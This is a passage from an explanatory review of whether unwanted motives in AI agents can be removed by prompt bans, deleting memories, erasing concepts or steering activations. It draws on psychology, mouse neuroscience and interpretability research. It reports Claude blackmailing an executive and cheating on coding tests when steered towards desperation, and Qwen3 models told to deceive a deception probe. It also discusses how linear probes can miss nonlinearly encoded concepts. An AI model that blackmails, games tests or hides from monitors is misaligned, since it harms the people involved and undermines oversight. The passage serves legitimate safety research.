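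To detect subtler influence, the researchers scored how close each text was in meaning to the concept, with higher scores meaning closer. The average score was 0.275 with the concept absent, 0.284 with it banned and 0.395 with it requested. In matched comparisons, the ban raised the score by 0.012 (d = 0.23), about a tenth of the increase from requesting the concept.

Even this small shift may have little to do with the banned concept. Telling the model not to mention something unrelated gave a higher score, 0.299. Part of that difference arises because the researchers excluded outputs naming the original concept under the direct ban but kept them under the unrelated ban. But the unrelated ban also scored higher than no ban, where they excluded nothing. Any ban may change how the model writes, perhaps by making it more specific or more cautious.

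Some concepts left clearer traces. Models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care. Developers train models to respond to that subject with offers of help, so this may be due more to safety training than to the ban.

### Rebound in next-word probabilities

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, concluded that models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to. They built ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts that name a topic, forbid a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. This text was related to the topic, grammatical filler with little content, or repetition of what came before. One prompt contains a request to write about farm animals, a ban on mentioning sheep, and then a discussion of cows and pigs.

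They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Instead of having the models write, they recorded the probability p that the forbidden word would come next. Their measure of rebound was

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(forbidden word at load ℓ) − average of log₂ p(forbidden word) at the heaviest load

Load ℓ is the length of the intervening text, ranked from 0 to 1 for each model, and the heaviest load is the top 5%. Each unit of the rebound Δ is a doubling of the probability. If a model gives "sheep" a probability of 4% straight after the ban and 0.5% after a thousand tokens about cows, the first probability is eight times the second, so the rebound is 3.

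By this measure, most of the models showed a rebound, usually strongest with related text and weakest with repetition. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or even negative rebound. Mann and colleagues guess that its architecture or its larger share of synthetic training data may explain this. In the Taboo experiment described earlier, the same model usually avoided forbidden words when told to.

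A positive value doesn't show that the ban backfired, because the formula compares the effect of the same instruction when less and more text follows it. Any word a model has just read tends to be more likely to come up again, an effect called *priming*, which fades as other text accumulates. "Write about sheep" would therefore probably also score above zero. Five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and OPT-2.7B, had no training in following instructions, so for them "do not mention sheep" is just text that contains the word "sheep".

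The measure also can't test ironic process theory's central prediction, that intrusions are most frequent when load is heaviest, because Δ averages zero at the heaviest load by definition. According to the paper's abstract, the rebound grows with longer distracting text, but the detailed results show it fading. In 26 of 27 combinations of model and text type, the rebound had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the load range. The exception, GPT-OSS-20B with repetition, had almost no rebound to begin with.

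Load also works somewhat differently for a model. A person memorising digits has less attention left for suppressing a thought. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however much it has read, so extra text mainly puts the instruction further back and gives the attention heads more words to draw on. A closer equivalent would be a hard problem that the model has to solve while obeying the ban.

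Mann and colleagues also defined a score that compares the ban with a neutral prompt of the same length, but their main results don't use it. That comparison would still mix the effect of naming the word with the effect of forbidding it, because the neutral prompt contains neither the word nor the ban. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare "Do not mention sheep" with a passing remark about sheep, placed equally far back in the context.

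The study does add a kind of evidence that the probes did not provide. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the forbidden word changed. About 27% of the heads raised it, 30% lowered it and the rest made little difference. Typically, 15 to 20 heads out of more than a thousand accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. Heads in the early layers mostly lowered the probability, while the middle layers had strong heads of both kinds. This suggests that the ban and the priming both act inside the model, with opposite effects on the word's probability.

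The two white bear papers are consistent with each other, because priming would produce both results. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a banned concept is much easier to read than one the prompt leaves out, and Mann and colleagues found that a word is more likely soon after the ban than long after it. Neither study shows that forbidding a concept makes it stronger than simply mentioning it would.

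### Thinking of aquariums

A better test would look for the forbidden concept while the model is doing something else, so that the measurement doesn't just pick up the words of the ban. Lindsey (2026) ran such a test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in 2025. He asked Claude models to write a particular sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums".

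He had already found a direction v in the activations that represents the word. For each token of the sentence, he measured how well the activations h lined up with that direction:

cos(v, h) = (v·h) ÷ (‖v‖ ‖h‖)

The value is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Since the sentence has nothing to do with aquariums, a positive value suggests that the model is representing the concept while it writes about something else.

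Models told not to think about aquariums still represented them above the baseline in certain layers, though less than models told to think about them. Lindsey found this in every model he tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. The results were similar when the prompt only offered a reward for thinking about the word. In the more recent models, the concept faded by the last layer, so they could represent it without being about to say it.

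*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, a later replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested 14 open models with between 0.3 billion and 235 billion weights. As its baseline, it used the same activations' alignment with unrelated concepts such as umbrellas, which is stricter than Lindsey's baseline of zero. All the models represented the word when told to think about it. When they were told not to, the alignment stayed near the baseline but was often slightly above it.

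The replication included prompts that only mention the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between such pairs was much smaller than the difference between telling a model to think about the word and telling it not to, so the models were responding to the instruction as well as to the word. More emphatic wording, such as "Whatever you do, do not think about" the word, gave no more control than the plain version.

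Even the smallest models showed the effect, with no clear trend by size. The replication therefore favours a simple mechanism that Lindsey had also proposed. An instruction to think about something may tag the coming sentence as worth attending to, and the attention heads then carry the concept into it. An instruction not to think about something would leave the sentence untagged or discourage attention. This mechanism does not require a monitor that searches for the forbidden thought. The slight excess above the baseline could be leftover priming, though a weak monitor would produce much the same result.

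These results are more favourable to bans than those of the probe studies. When a concept is irrelevant to the task, a model told not to think about it mostly doesn't, even internally. But the sentence gave the model no reason to think of aquariums, whereas an agent with an unwanted goal has a reason to think of whatever would advance that goal.

The replication also tested a case in which the model needed the concept. The researchers told two Qwen3 models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so, while a probe trained to detect deception read their activations. In some runs, the prompt also told the model to suppress the features the probe was meant to detect, or described deception as irrelevant to the task. None of these instructions lowered the probe's performance by more than noise. The larger model answered 74% of the hazardous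 questions correctly when it was honest, 22% when told to deceive, and 21% when also told to hide the deception from the probe, so it was still deceiving under that instruction.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a model's activations, since a model that could clear them on request could hide from a monitor, but it is a problem for topic bans. The researchers tested only two models from one family and one kind of deception, but their result suggests that a model can't easily set aside a concept that its current task depends on.

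### What a ban in a prompt achieves

A ban in a prompt has a good chance of meeting only the weakest of the four standards set out at the start, that the idea is not expressed. In the Taboo experiment, instructed models usually avoided the forbidden words. This is useful when the words themselves are the problem, as when a shop doesn't want its chatbot to discuss a competitor, but less so when the problem is the idea, because a model can convey an idea in other words. The standard also covers actions, and none of these experiments tested whether a model told not to think about a plan would stop carrying it out. The forbidden subjects were mostly ordinary concepts that the models had no reason to pursue.

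If the aim is to keep a model from representing a subject at all, banning it in the prompt can be worse than not mentioning it. The probes would have found little trace of white bears if the prompt had never mentioned them. If a subject was going to come up anyway, a ban may reduce how strongly the model represents it, as it did with aquariums compared with an instruction to think about them. A prompt ban therefore makes most sense for subjects the model would otherwise raise, and least sense for dangerous ideas it might never have had, for which an external filter is better.

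A ban leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't prevent recovery through further training. Researchers could bring the concept back without a relearning test by deleting the sentence that forbids it.

A ban that states an idea outright, such as a ban on skipping the safety scan, can't stop the model from reaching that idea again. A model that reliably follows instructions may still obey the ban, but one that mostly responds to its score has been given a hint about how to raise it.

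Wording the instruction positively might avoid the hint. Mann and colleagues suggest, but did not test, telling a model what to focus on instead of what to avoid, much as Wegner gave his students a red Volkswagen to think about. The warehouse operator could write "Scan every parcel before dispatch" to ask for the same behaviour without describing the shortcut. But the agent would still earn a higher score for finding a way round the new instruction.

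## Internal states that persist without a memory of their cause

Someone who avoids thinking about food for an hour is still hungry afterwards. Hunger is neither a thought nor a memory, so banning thoughts of food or deleting memories of it doesn't remove the hunger. Amnesic patients can likewise stay sad after forgetting the film that made them sad. If an AI system had states like these, its operator could erase every mention of a goal and still leave a state that inclined the system towards it.

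### Four marks of a persistent state

A *persistent internal state* is a condition that outlasts the event that caused it and biases many later choices. Researchers who study emotion in animals need definitions that don't depend on self-report, because animals can't describe their feelings. *Animal emotion*, a review of such definitions, discusses one in which an emotion is any internal state of the central nervous system that gives rise to physiological, behavioural and cognitive responses. This definition leaves open whether the animal feels anything, so researchers can ask whether a machine has a similar state without first settling whether machines have feelings.

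In 2014, the neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed a list of features that such states share. As *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* describes the list, emotions are positive or negative, tend to outlive their trigger, can be weak or strong, and generalise, so that the same emotion can arise in different contexts or from different triggers. For judging whether deletion or a ban could remove a motive, a slightly different list is more useful:

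1. The state outlasts its trigger. Researchers can test this by removing the trigger and continuing to measure.
2. It varies in strength, so a stronger or longer trigger should have a larger effect.
3. It affects many behaviours, including some that have nothing to do with the trigger.
4. It returns after a disturbance. If something pushes it down and then lets go, it comes back.

The first two marks come directly from Anderson and Adolphs. The third also concerns generalisation, but it covers the variety of effects instead of the variety of triggers. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* calls the whole arrangement "fan-in/fan-out", because many kinds of stimulus feed into one state, which sets off many coordinated responses. The fourth mark comes from the mathematics of changing systems. It matters most for bans, because a state that never returned would need to be suppressed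 only once.

According to *Examining affective structure in chickens*, some punishments may have mild but long-lasting effects, while others have powerful but brief ones. A strong reaction is therefore not evidence that the state behind it will last.

### Hunger after the hunger neurons fall silent

AgRP neurons are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that governs many innate behaviours. They grow more active as an animal goes without food. Activating them makes a mouse eat voraciously, and silencing them makes it stop. But recordings from awake mice showed that the neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite, so it was unclear how they could drive eating.

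Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, tested whether the earlier activity was enough. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a laser can switch them on. They stimulated the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, then turned the laser off and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after a night without food. Every mouse did so on its first trial, but mice without the light-sensitive protein did not.

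One minute of stimulation raised the amount eaten from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect grew with longer stimulation and levelled off at about 30 minutes. Waiting half an hour after stimulation to offer food reduced the effect only modestly. In a task where each pellet required three more lever presses than the last, stimulated mice pressed the working lever 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times. They had been free to eat beforehand, so they had no recent fast to remember, and deleting a memory would not have removed their appetite.

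Even a very strong drive, however, can evidently disappear with its trigger. When the researchers stimulated thirst neurons while water was available, mice licked the spout 508 times, compared with 3 for unstimulated mice. When they instead stimulated the same neurons for an hour and stopped before giving the mice water, the mice drank no more than usual.

The same laboratory later looked for what keeps the hunger going (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*). AgRP neurons release three chemical messengers, and the researchers blocked each in turn. Only blocking neuropeptide Y (NPY) abolished the lasting effect. When the laser alternated between two minutes on and two minutes off, normal mice ate equally in both periods, while mice without NPY stopped eating within seconds of the light going off. Restoring NPY only in the AgRP neurons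 brought the lasting hunger back. The researchers estimated that the signal takes about 4 minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to decay.

However, *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions* found that mice without NPY started to eat more once the laser had been on for an hour. It also found no significant difference between groups in how much they ate in the hour after the laser was turned off. But the mice in this study could eat during the stimulation, so the normal ones may already have been full.

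Chen and colleagues note that in earlier studies, deleting the gene for NPY also had little effect on how much mice ate or weighed. A mouse without NPY loses one way of staying hungry but still gets hungry and eats. Anyone who finds the part of an AI system that carries a motive should therefore check whether other parts can carry it too.

### How a suppressed value climbs back

The stimulated mice were not actually short of energy, so nothing renewed their hunger and it faded. In a mouse that has gone without food, hormones reflect the shortage until it eats. A distraction may suppress its hunger for a while, but the shortage will bring the hunger back.

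A value or set of values towards which a system tends to move is an *attractor*. The simplest kind is a single point, as in the rule

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(s − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the strength of the hunger at step t, s is the level that the current shortage supports, and k is the share of the gap between them that closes at each step. Suppose s is 8 and k is 0.5, and a distraction pushes x from 8 down to 0. Over the next four steps, x climbs to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. A second distraction would only restart the climb. A meal, by contrast, lowers s. If s falls to 1, x drops from 7.5 to about 4.3, 2.6 and 1.8 over the next three steps, and it stays low without further effort. In this example the shortage is the source of the motive, and neither suppression nor forgetting changes it.

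Other systems have a *line attractor*, which is a row of resting points instead of a single one. A push off the line soon dies away, but a push along the line leaves the system at a new resting point. Real line attractors are only approximate, so activity along them slowly leaks away. After t seconds, the share of a push along the line that remains is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the system's time constant. After 20 seconds, 82% remains if the time constant is 100 seconds, but only 2% if it is 5 seconds.

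### Aggressiveness in mice

One such line seems to track how aggressive a mouse is. Shining gradually stronger light on certain neurons in the lower, outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus makes a male mouse sniff, then mount as a show of dominance, then attack. But few of these neurons fire specifically during natural attacks. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) therefore analysed the neurons as a group in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, using recordings from six mice as they met intruders in their home cages.

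They fitted a model that reduces the activity of all the recorded neurons to seven or eight numbers and estimates how quickly each one decays. One number stood out for its slow decay, with an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mice sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while they mounted it and 0.82 while they attacked. They had not given the model any information about which behaviour was which.

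This activity also outlasted individual attacks. An attack took about 5 seconds on average, while the phase of brain activity in which attacks were most likely lasted about 80 seconds. After the researchers removed the intruder, the activity took tens of seconds to fade, and longer in more aggressive mice. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes recordings in which the activity stayed high for minutes. A mouse that meets a different intruder during that time is quicker and more likely to attack.

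These recordings could not show whether the neurons maintain the state themselves or follow signals from elsewhere. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* by disturbing the state directly. They held mice's heads still while the mice watched others fight, which produces the same slow activity as fighting. After the fighters had gone, they used light to stimulate just five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

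When the researchers targeted neurons that contributed to the slow activity, each pulse moved the activity further along the line. It slipped back only part of the way before the next pulse, and it stopped advancing after the third. When they targeted neurons linked to a faster signal, the activity jumped off the line and soon returned to roughly where it had been. If they first moved the activity along the line and then pushed it off, it returned to the new position, not the original one.

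By the fourth mark, aggressiveness in these mice returns after some disturbances but not others. A push that lowered the activity along the line should leave it lower, whereas an underfed animal's hunger would rise again. A calmed mouse might therefore stay calm until the next intruder arrived. The experiment shows that the activity persists, but the stimulation did not visibly change what the restrained mice did, so the evidence that this activity reflects a motive comes mainly from other experiments.

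Like lasting hunger, the aggressive state depends on neuropeptides, the family of messengers that includes NPY. Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues found in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* that the line attractor needs these messengers. Persistence also varies with the behaviour. Nair and colleagues found no line attractor in a neighbouring region, the medial preoptic area, during mating or fights. But in mice that attacked pups, activity there followed a prolonged aggressive state more closely than it followed single acts, according to *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*.

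### Byrnes's model of thoughts and drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a model of the brain that explains why blocking a thought would leave a drive like hunger intact. He divides the brain into a system that learns from experience and a largely innate *steering system*, which he places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning system contains everything a person knows and produces thoughts, including plans. The steering system contains no knowledge of biscuits or bakeries, and it can't evaluate a thought by its subject.

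Predictors that Byrnes calls *thought assessors* connect the two. They learn from experience to turn a thought into predictions the steering system can use, such as "this will probably lead to eating". The steering system combines these predictions with the state of the body and approves or rejects the thought. If approved, the thought continues and may lead to action. Otherwise, another thought replaces it.

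A much simplified version of the judgement for a hungry person is

value of a thought = h × f − c

where h is hunger from 0 to 1, f is the amount of food the assessors predict and c is the effort involved. Suppose that reading a book always has a value of 2.

| Thought | f | c | Value when hungry (h = 0.9) | Value after a meal (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a biscuit from the tin | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
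| Walk to the bakery | 10 | 3 | 6 | −2 |
| Go on reading | – | – | 2 | 2 |

If someone could stop this hungry person from ever thinking about the biscuit tin, the person would think of the bakery instead. If the bakery were blocked too, any other plan that seemed likely to bring food at reasonable effort would still be more attractive than reading the book. Blocking particular subjects doesn't remove the hunger, which makes a thought attractive if it leads the person to expect food, and thoughts on many subjects can do that. A meal makes all the food plans less attractive at once, including those nobody has thought of yet.

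Blocking a thought could have more effect if a want has become attached to that particular thought. In the model, this can happen because the brain credits something good to whatever thought is active at that moment, which makes the thought itself attractive. Byrnes used to take out his phone to read Twitter, and later found himself reaching for it without knowing why. He thinks the brain makes no basic distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it for itself. Weakening the appeal of the thought could then remove the want.

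Byrnes's theory goes well beyond what the mouse experiments can test. The experiments support one part of it, since stimulating AgRP neurons made mice eat and work for food without giving them any particular plan. He developed the theory to think about future AI systems that might be built like brains, so it doesn't automatically apply to language models.

### What a language model can carry forward

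The closest thing to a steering system in most language models is the reward signal used in reinforcement learning, which normally stops when training ends. After that, no signal evaluates each thought as it occurs. An agent may still have a live score to respond to, such as the warehouse agent's parcels per hour, but it learns that score from the text it reads.

Within a session, both the text and the cached activations can carry a state. An insult at the start of a conversation can affect a much later reply, even if no part of the network stays active in between, because attention heads still draw on the earlier text. Once the session ends, only saved notes can carry a reaction to something that happened in it, because the weights hold only general tendencies.

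The most detailed evidence on such states comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt the emotion without naming it. For each emotion e, they calculated a direction in the activations:

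v_e = average activations for stories about e − average activations for all the emotions

They also removed patterns that appeared in unemotional text. The resulting directions responded to meaning as well as to words. For example, the "terrified" direction was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 mg of a painkiller and feeling great than when the reported dose was 1,000 mg.

The researchers then steered the model along these directions. In one test, the model played a company's email assistant that learned it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In another, the model had to write code to add up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. The numbers in the lists used to check the code happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could cheat with a formula that would fail on other lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed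 the executive or cheated. The steering strength was 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the activations.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from desperation and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. The representations also affected ordinary preferences. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and steering with "hostile" made it less likely. The blackmail tests used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone.

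When steering towards desperation led the model to cheat, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so a filter on its words would have missed that state. Steering away from calm did leave traces in the text, such as outbursts in capital letters.

### A lasting mood or the passage at hand?

Despite their influence, these representations mostly did not track a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues describe them as "locally scoped", meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model's representations tend to change to match the sentence. The same directions also represented the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories, so a high reading for "desperate" does not by itself mean that the assistant is in a desperate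 situation.

The researchers searched for a more lasting signal. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but sometimes hid it or talked about something else. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages it picked out had little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

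This doesn't rule out a lasting state. The researchers suggest that one might exist in a form their probes can't read, or in cached activations that the model uses when needed. Earlier text does affect later activations. In one test, a user said that a marriage had been going either well or badly, then described the same anniversary party in the same words. Just before the model replied, its "happy" direction was clearly more active when the marriage had been going well.

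Training had also given the model something like a temperament. Compared with the version that had only learned to predict text, the finished model had higher readings for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lower ones for "playful" and "spiteful". The shift was similar for neutral and upsetting prompts. Since the shift comes from the weights, it would be present at the start of every session.

The researchers warn against simply training a model not to show such emotions. The model might learn to conceal the representations instead of losing them, and then become secretive or dishonest in other ways. They present this as a risk and did not test it. They also note that a model with no negative representations might fail to respond properly to situations that should cause concern.

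### How far the analogy holds

Claude's emotion representations fit two of the four marks well. They vary in strength, and they affect many behaviours, from blackmail to the choice between harmless activities. Stronger steering generally has larger effects, but anger was an exception. At low strength it increased blackmail, while at high strength it led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with.

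They fit the first mark only in a weaker sense. A representation can reactivate repeatedly because its trigger is still in the text, which is more like rereading a distressing letter than staying upset after losing it. Clearing the session and any notes about it should therefore remove the model's desperation.

The desperation may soon return, though, because the agent's situation often outlasts its session. In the coding example, the "desperate" direction grew more active as tests failed and less active once the cheating solution passed. In another session, it rose when the model registered how much of its token budget it had used. If an operator clears the transcript and gives the agent the same impossible tests, the agent will fail them again. The unfinished task then plays the role that an energy shortage plays in hunger, and deleting thoughts or memories can't remove it because it lies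 outside the network.

It is less clear whether the state returns after a disturbance inside the network. In the blackmail tests, the researchers steered the model throughout, so the results don't show what happens when steering stops. Some models recover while still being steered, but they could do so by rereading their instructions, without any lasting state.

In an experiment modelled on the hunger studies, researchers could steer a model towards desperation while it reads a fixed, neutral text, then stop steering and give it several unrelated tasks. In a comparison run, the model would read the same text without steering. Since the words would be identical, any difference in behaviour would have to come from the cached activations, and it should disappear if the researchers recomputed those activations from the text.

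One proposed experiment would test a more natural cause, such as a series of failed tests, by adding a fixed passage after the failures and then blocking the attention heads from looking back at them. If the model then immediately behaved normally, it had been relying on a record of the failures. The case for a persistent state would be much stronger if the model's behaviour stayed abnormal across many kinds of task, differed more from normal after more failures, and became abnormal again after a brief push towards calm. The later activations would then be carrying the state forward without access to the failures that started it.

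The most demanding test would be to clear the text, the cache and the notes as well. If an ordinary language model with unchanged weights still behaved differently because of an earlier session, the most likely explanation would be that someone forgot to delete a file. But a system that changed its weights or some other internal memory while it worked could still be affected by the earlier session, and its operator could not reset it by deleting its records.

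## Erasing or steering a concept inside the network

Besides deleting an agent's records, operators can change the activations its network computes. Erasing a concept from these activations should stop later layers from using it, while steering makes the concept stronger or weaker. In the tests described above, steering Claude away from desperation stopped it from blackmailing anyone. Whether such a change lasts depends on how the network encodes the concept and on how the rest of the network responds.

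### A concept as a direction

At each layer, the activations for a word form a list of numbers, often thousands long. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. For many concepts, the points for inputs that involve the concept lie to one side of the points for inputs that don't. Researchers can estimate this shift by subtracting one group's average from the other's. They then scale the difference to a length of 1 to get a direction v.

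The product h·v measures how far the activations h lie along that direction. *Projection* subtracts exactly that amount:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose the activations are two numbers and v is (1, 0). An input with the concept gives (3, 4) and an input without it gives (−2, 4). Projection turns both into (0, 4), so later layers receive the same values for both inputs. Steering adds the same multiple of v to the activations for every input. With a strength of −3, the two points become (0, 4) and (−5, 4), which are as far apart as before. Steering can therefore change what a network does with a concept while leaving the concept as readable as it was.

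### What LEACE guarantees

The numbers in a real list of activations tend to rise and fall together, so a simple projection can disturb more than it needs to. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest edit that removes a concept from the view of linear readers. Their formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations and μ is its average over many inputs. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. P then keeps only the part of the rescaled activations that varies with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from x. For a concept that is either present or absent, it removes at most one direction.

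Afterwards, inputs with the concept have the same average activations as inputs without it. Belrose and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a guarantee about linear predictors, which add up the activations with fixed weights. No such predictor can detect the concept with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, including those normally used to train probes. The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activations. If two groups have the same average activations, their average scores are also the same, and with a convex loss, variation around that average score cannot lower the expected loss.

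The method can remove information that a network depends on. In one test, Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions instead left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, probably because it also damaged other information. An experimenter using that method would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

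In another test, the researchers erased gender from an older model's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that used these representations to predict people's professions fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between its rates of correct predictions for men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations. Making gender undetectable to linear classifiers evidently left some related information in place.

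He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the formula. They studied cases where an unwanted concept is associated with something the system needs. For example, a hospital might share numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide which patients have a chest tube. Patients with tubes are more likely to have a collapsed lung. If the representations still show the diagnosis, the averages for patients with and without tubes can be equal overall only if they differ among patients with the same diagnosis.

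He and colleagues proved that any edit that hides the tube from linear readers, both overall and within each diagnosis, also removes the linear signal for the diagnosis. In their tests on X-rays, LEACE left chest tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own version applies a single edit to all the representations, chosen so that patients with and without tubes have the same average representation within each diagnosis. It kept more of the useful signal, but the diagnosis still helped predict the tube. The same difficulty would arise for an agent if an unwanted concept usually occurred together with one its job required.

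### A concept that linear readers miss

A concept can satisfy the LEACE guarantee and still be completely recoverable. Suppose the warehouse agent represents two facts about each parcel. The value x₁ is 1 if the parcel's label records a scan and −1 if it doesn't, and x₂ is defined the same way for the scanner's log. All four combinations are equally common. The concept to erase is "the records disagree", or the *exclusive or* (XOR) of the two facts, which might indicate a skipped scan.

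| Label, x₁ | Log, x₂ | Do the records disagree? | Product x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | −1 |

When the records agree, the average of the two points is (0, 0). When they disagree, it is also (0, 0). The activations already meet the condition that LEACE is meant to create, so P is zero and the formula changes nothing. A linear probe trained in the usual way would learn to give a probability of 50% for every parcel. (Someone could still draw a line that classifies three of the four cases correctly, because the guarantee concerns convex losses and not the number of right answers.)

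A nonlinear reader only has to multiply the two numbers. A later layer of the network could do an equivalent calculation with two simple units:

f = ½[max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)]

This gives 1 when the records disagree and 0 when they agree. The agent could therefore act on the concept every time, even though a linear probe would not detect it.

The example doesn't show that networks normally encode motives this way. Belrose and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks often store features linearly, in which case linear erasure may be enough. But they doubt that erasure can block every nonlinear method of recovering a concept without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in something like encrypted form. A linear probe's failure to find the concept is therefore good evidence of erasure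 only if the network uses the concept linearly.

### When other parts of the network compensate

Researchers often *ablate* a part of a network, which means replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on other text. If the rest of the network makes up for some of the loss, they call this *self-repair*. They usually measure it in *logits*, the raw scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities.

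In the best-known early study, *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) gave a model with 7 billion weights the beginnings of 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer of attention heads at a time and measured how far the logit of the model's preferred answer fell. When they ablated middle layers, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some other late layers that normally lower that logit lowered it less.

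In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the effect when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Possibly 30% of it came from *normalisation*, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Ablating a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

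A more recent study argues that much of it does, and that the network isn't responding to damage at all. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the right answer, and a later part always subtracts 40% of whatever the first part adds. The total is 3. If researchers remove the first part, the later part subtracts nothing, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. The later part is still following its usual rule, even though it looks as if something repaired 2 of the 5.

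Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, looked for such counterweights in four models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured how much 81 later directions contributed to the right answer. For each direction they fitted the line

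E(λ) = a + γλ

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they take the value for the opposite answer. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it helps the right answer more as the main signal weakens. Of the 81 directions, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal, while 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the results at two others fairly well. A backup that switched on only after damage would have produced a jump.

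Ahmad and colleagues chose directions associated with words for truth and falsehood, so the large share of counterweights may not be typical. But their result suggests that self-repair can happen without a mechanism that detects an intervention and works against it.

Self-repair may also be weaker in larger models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models on sentences such as one in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, where the model should predict "Mary". They ablated heads that retrieve the right name until those heads' direct contribution had fallen by 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. In the largest, with 12 billion weights, about 0.38 of the loss remained.

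The difference came partly from attention heads that suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. In the intact small model, these heads reduced the correct name's lead by about 25% of its final value, compared with about 5% in the large model. The small model therefore had more suppression to lose when the signal weakened, which fits the account of Ahmad and colleagues.

These results are encouraging for erasing something from a large model, but the DeepMind model had 7 billion weights and still recovered most of what it lost. That study used a different model, removed whole layers and tested factual knowledge, so size is only one of several possible reasons for the difference. All of these experiments measured how well a network predicts a single word, and none ablated a motive. A motive that influences thousands of choices could have more backups than the name "Mary", or it could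 depend on one component with no backup.

### Recovering while someone is still steering

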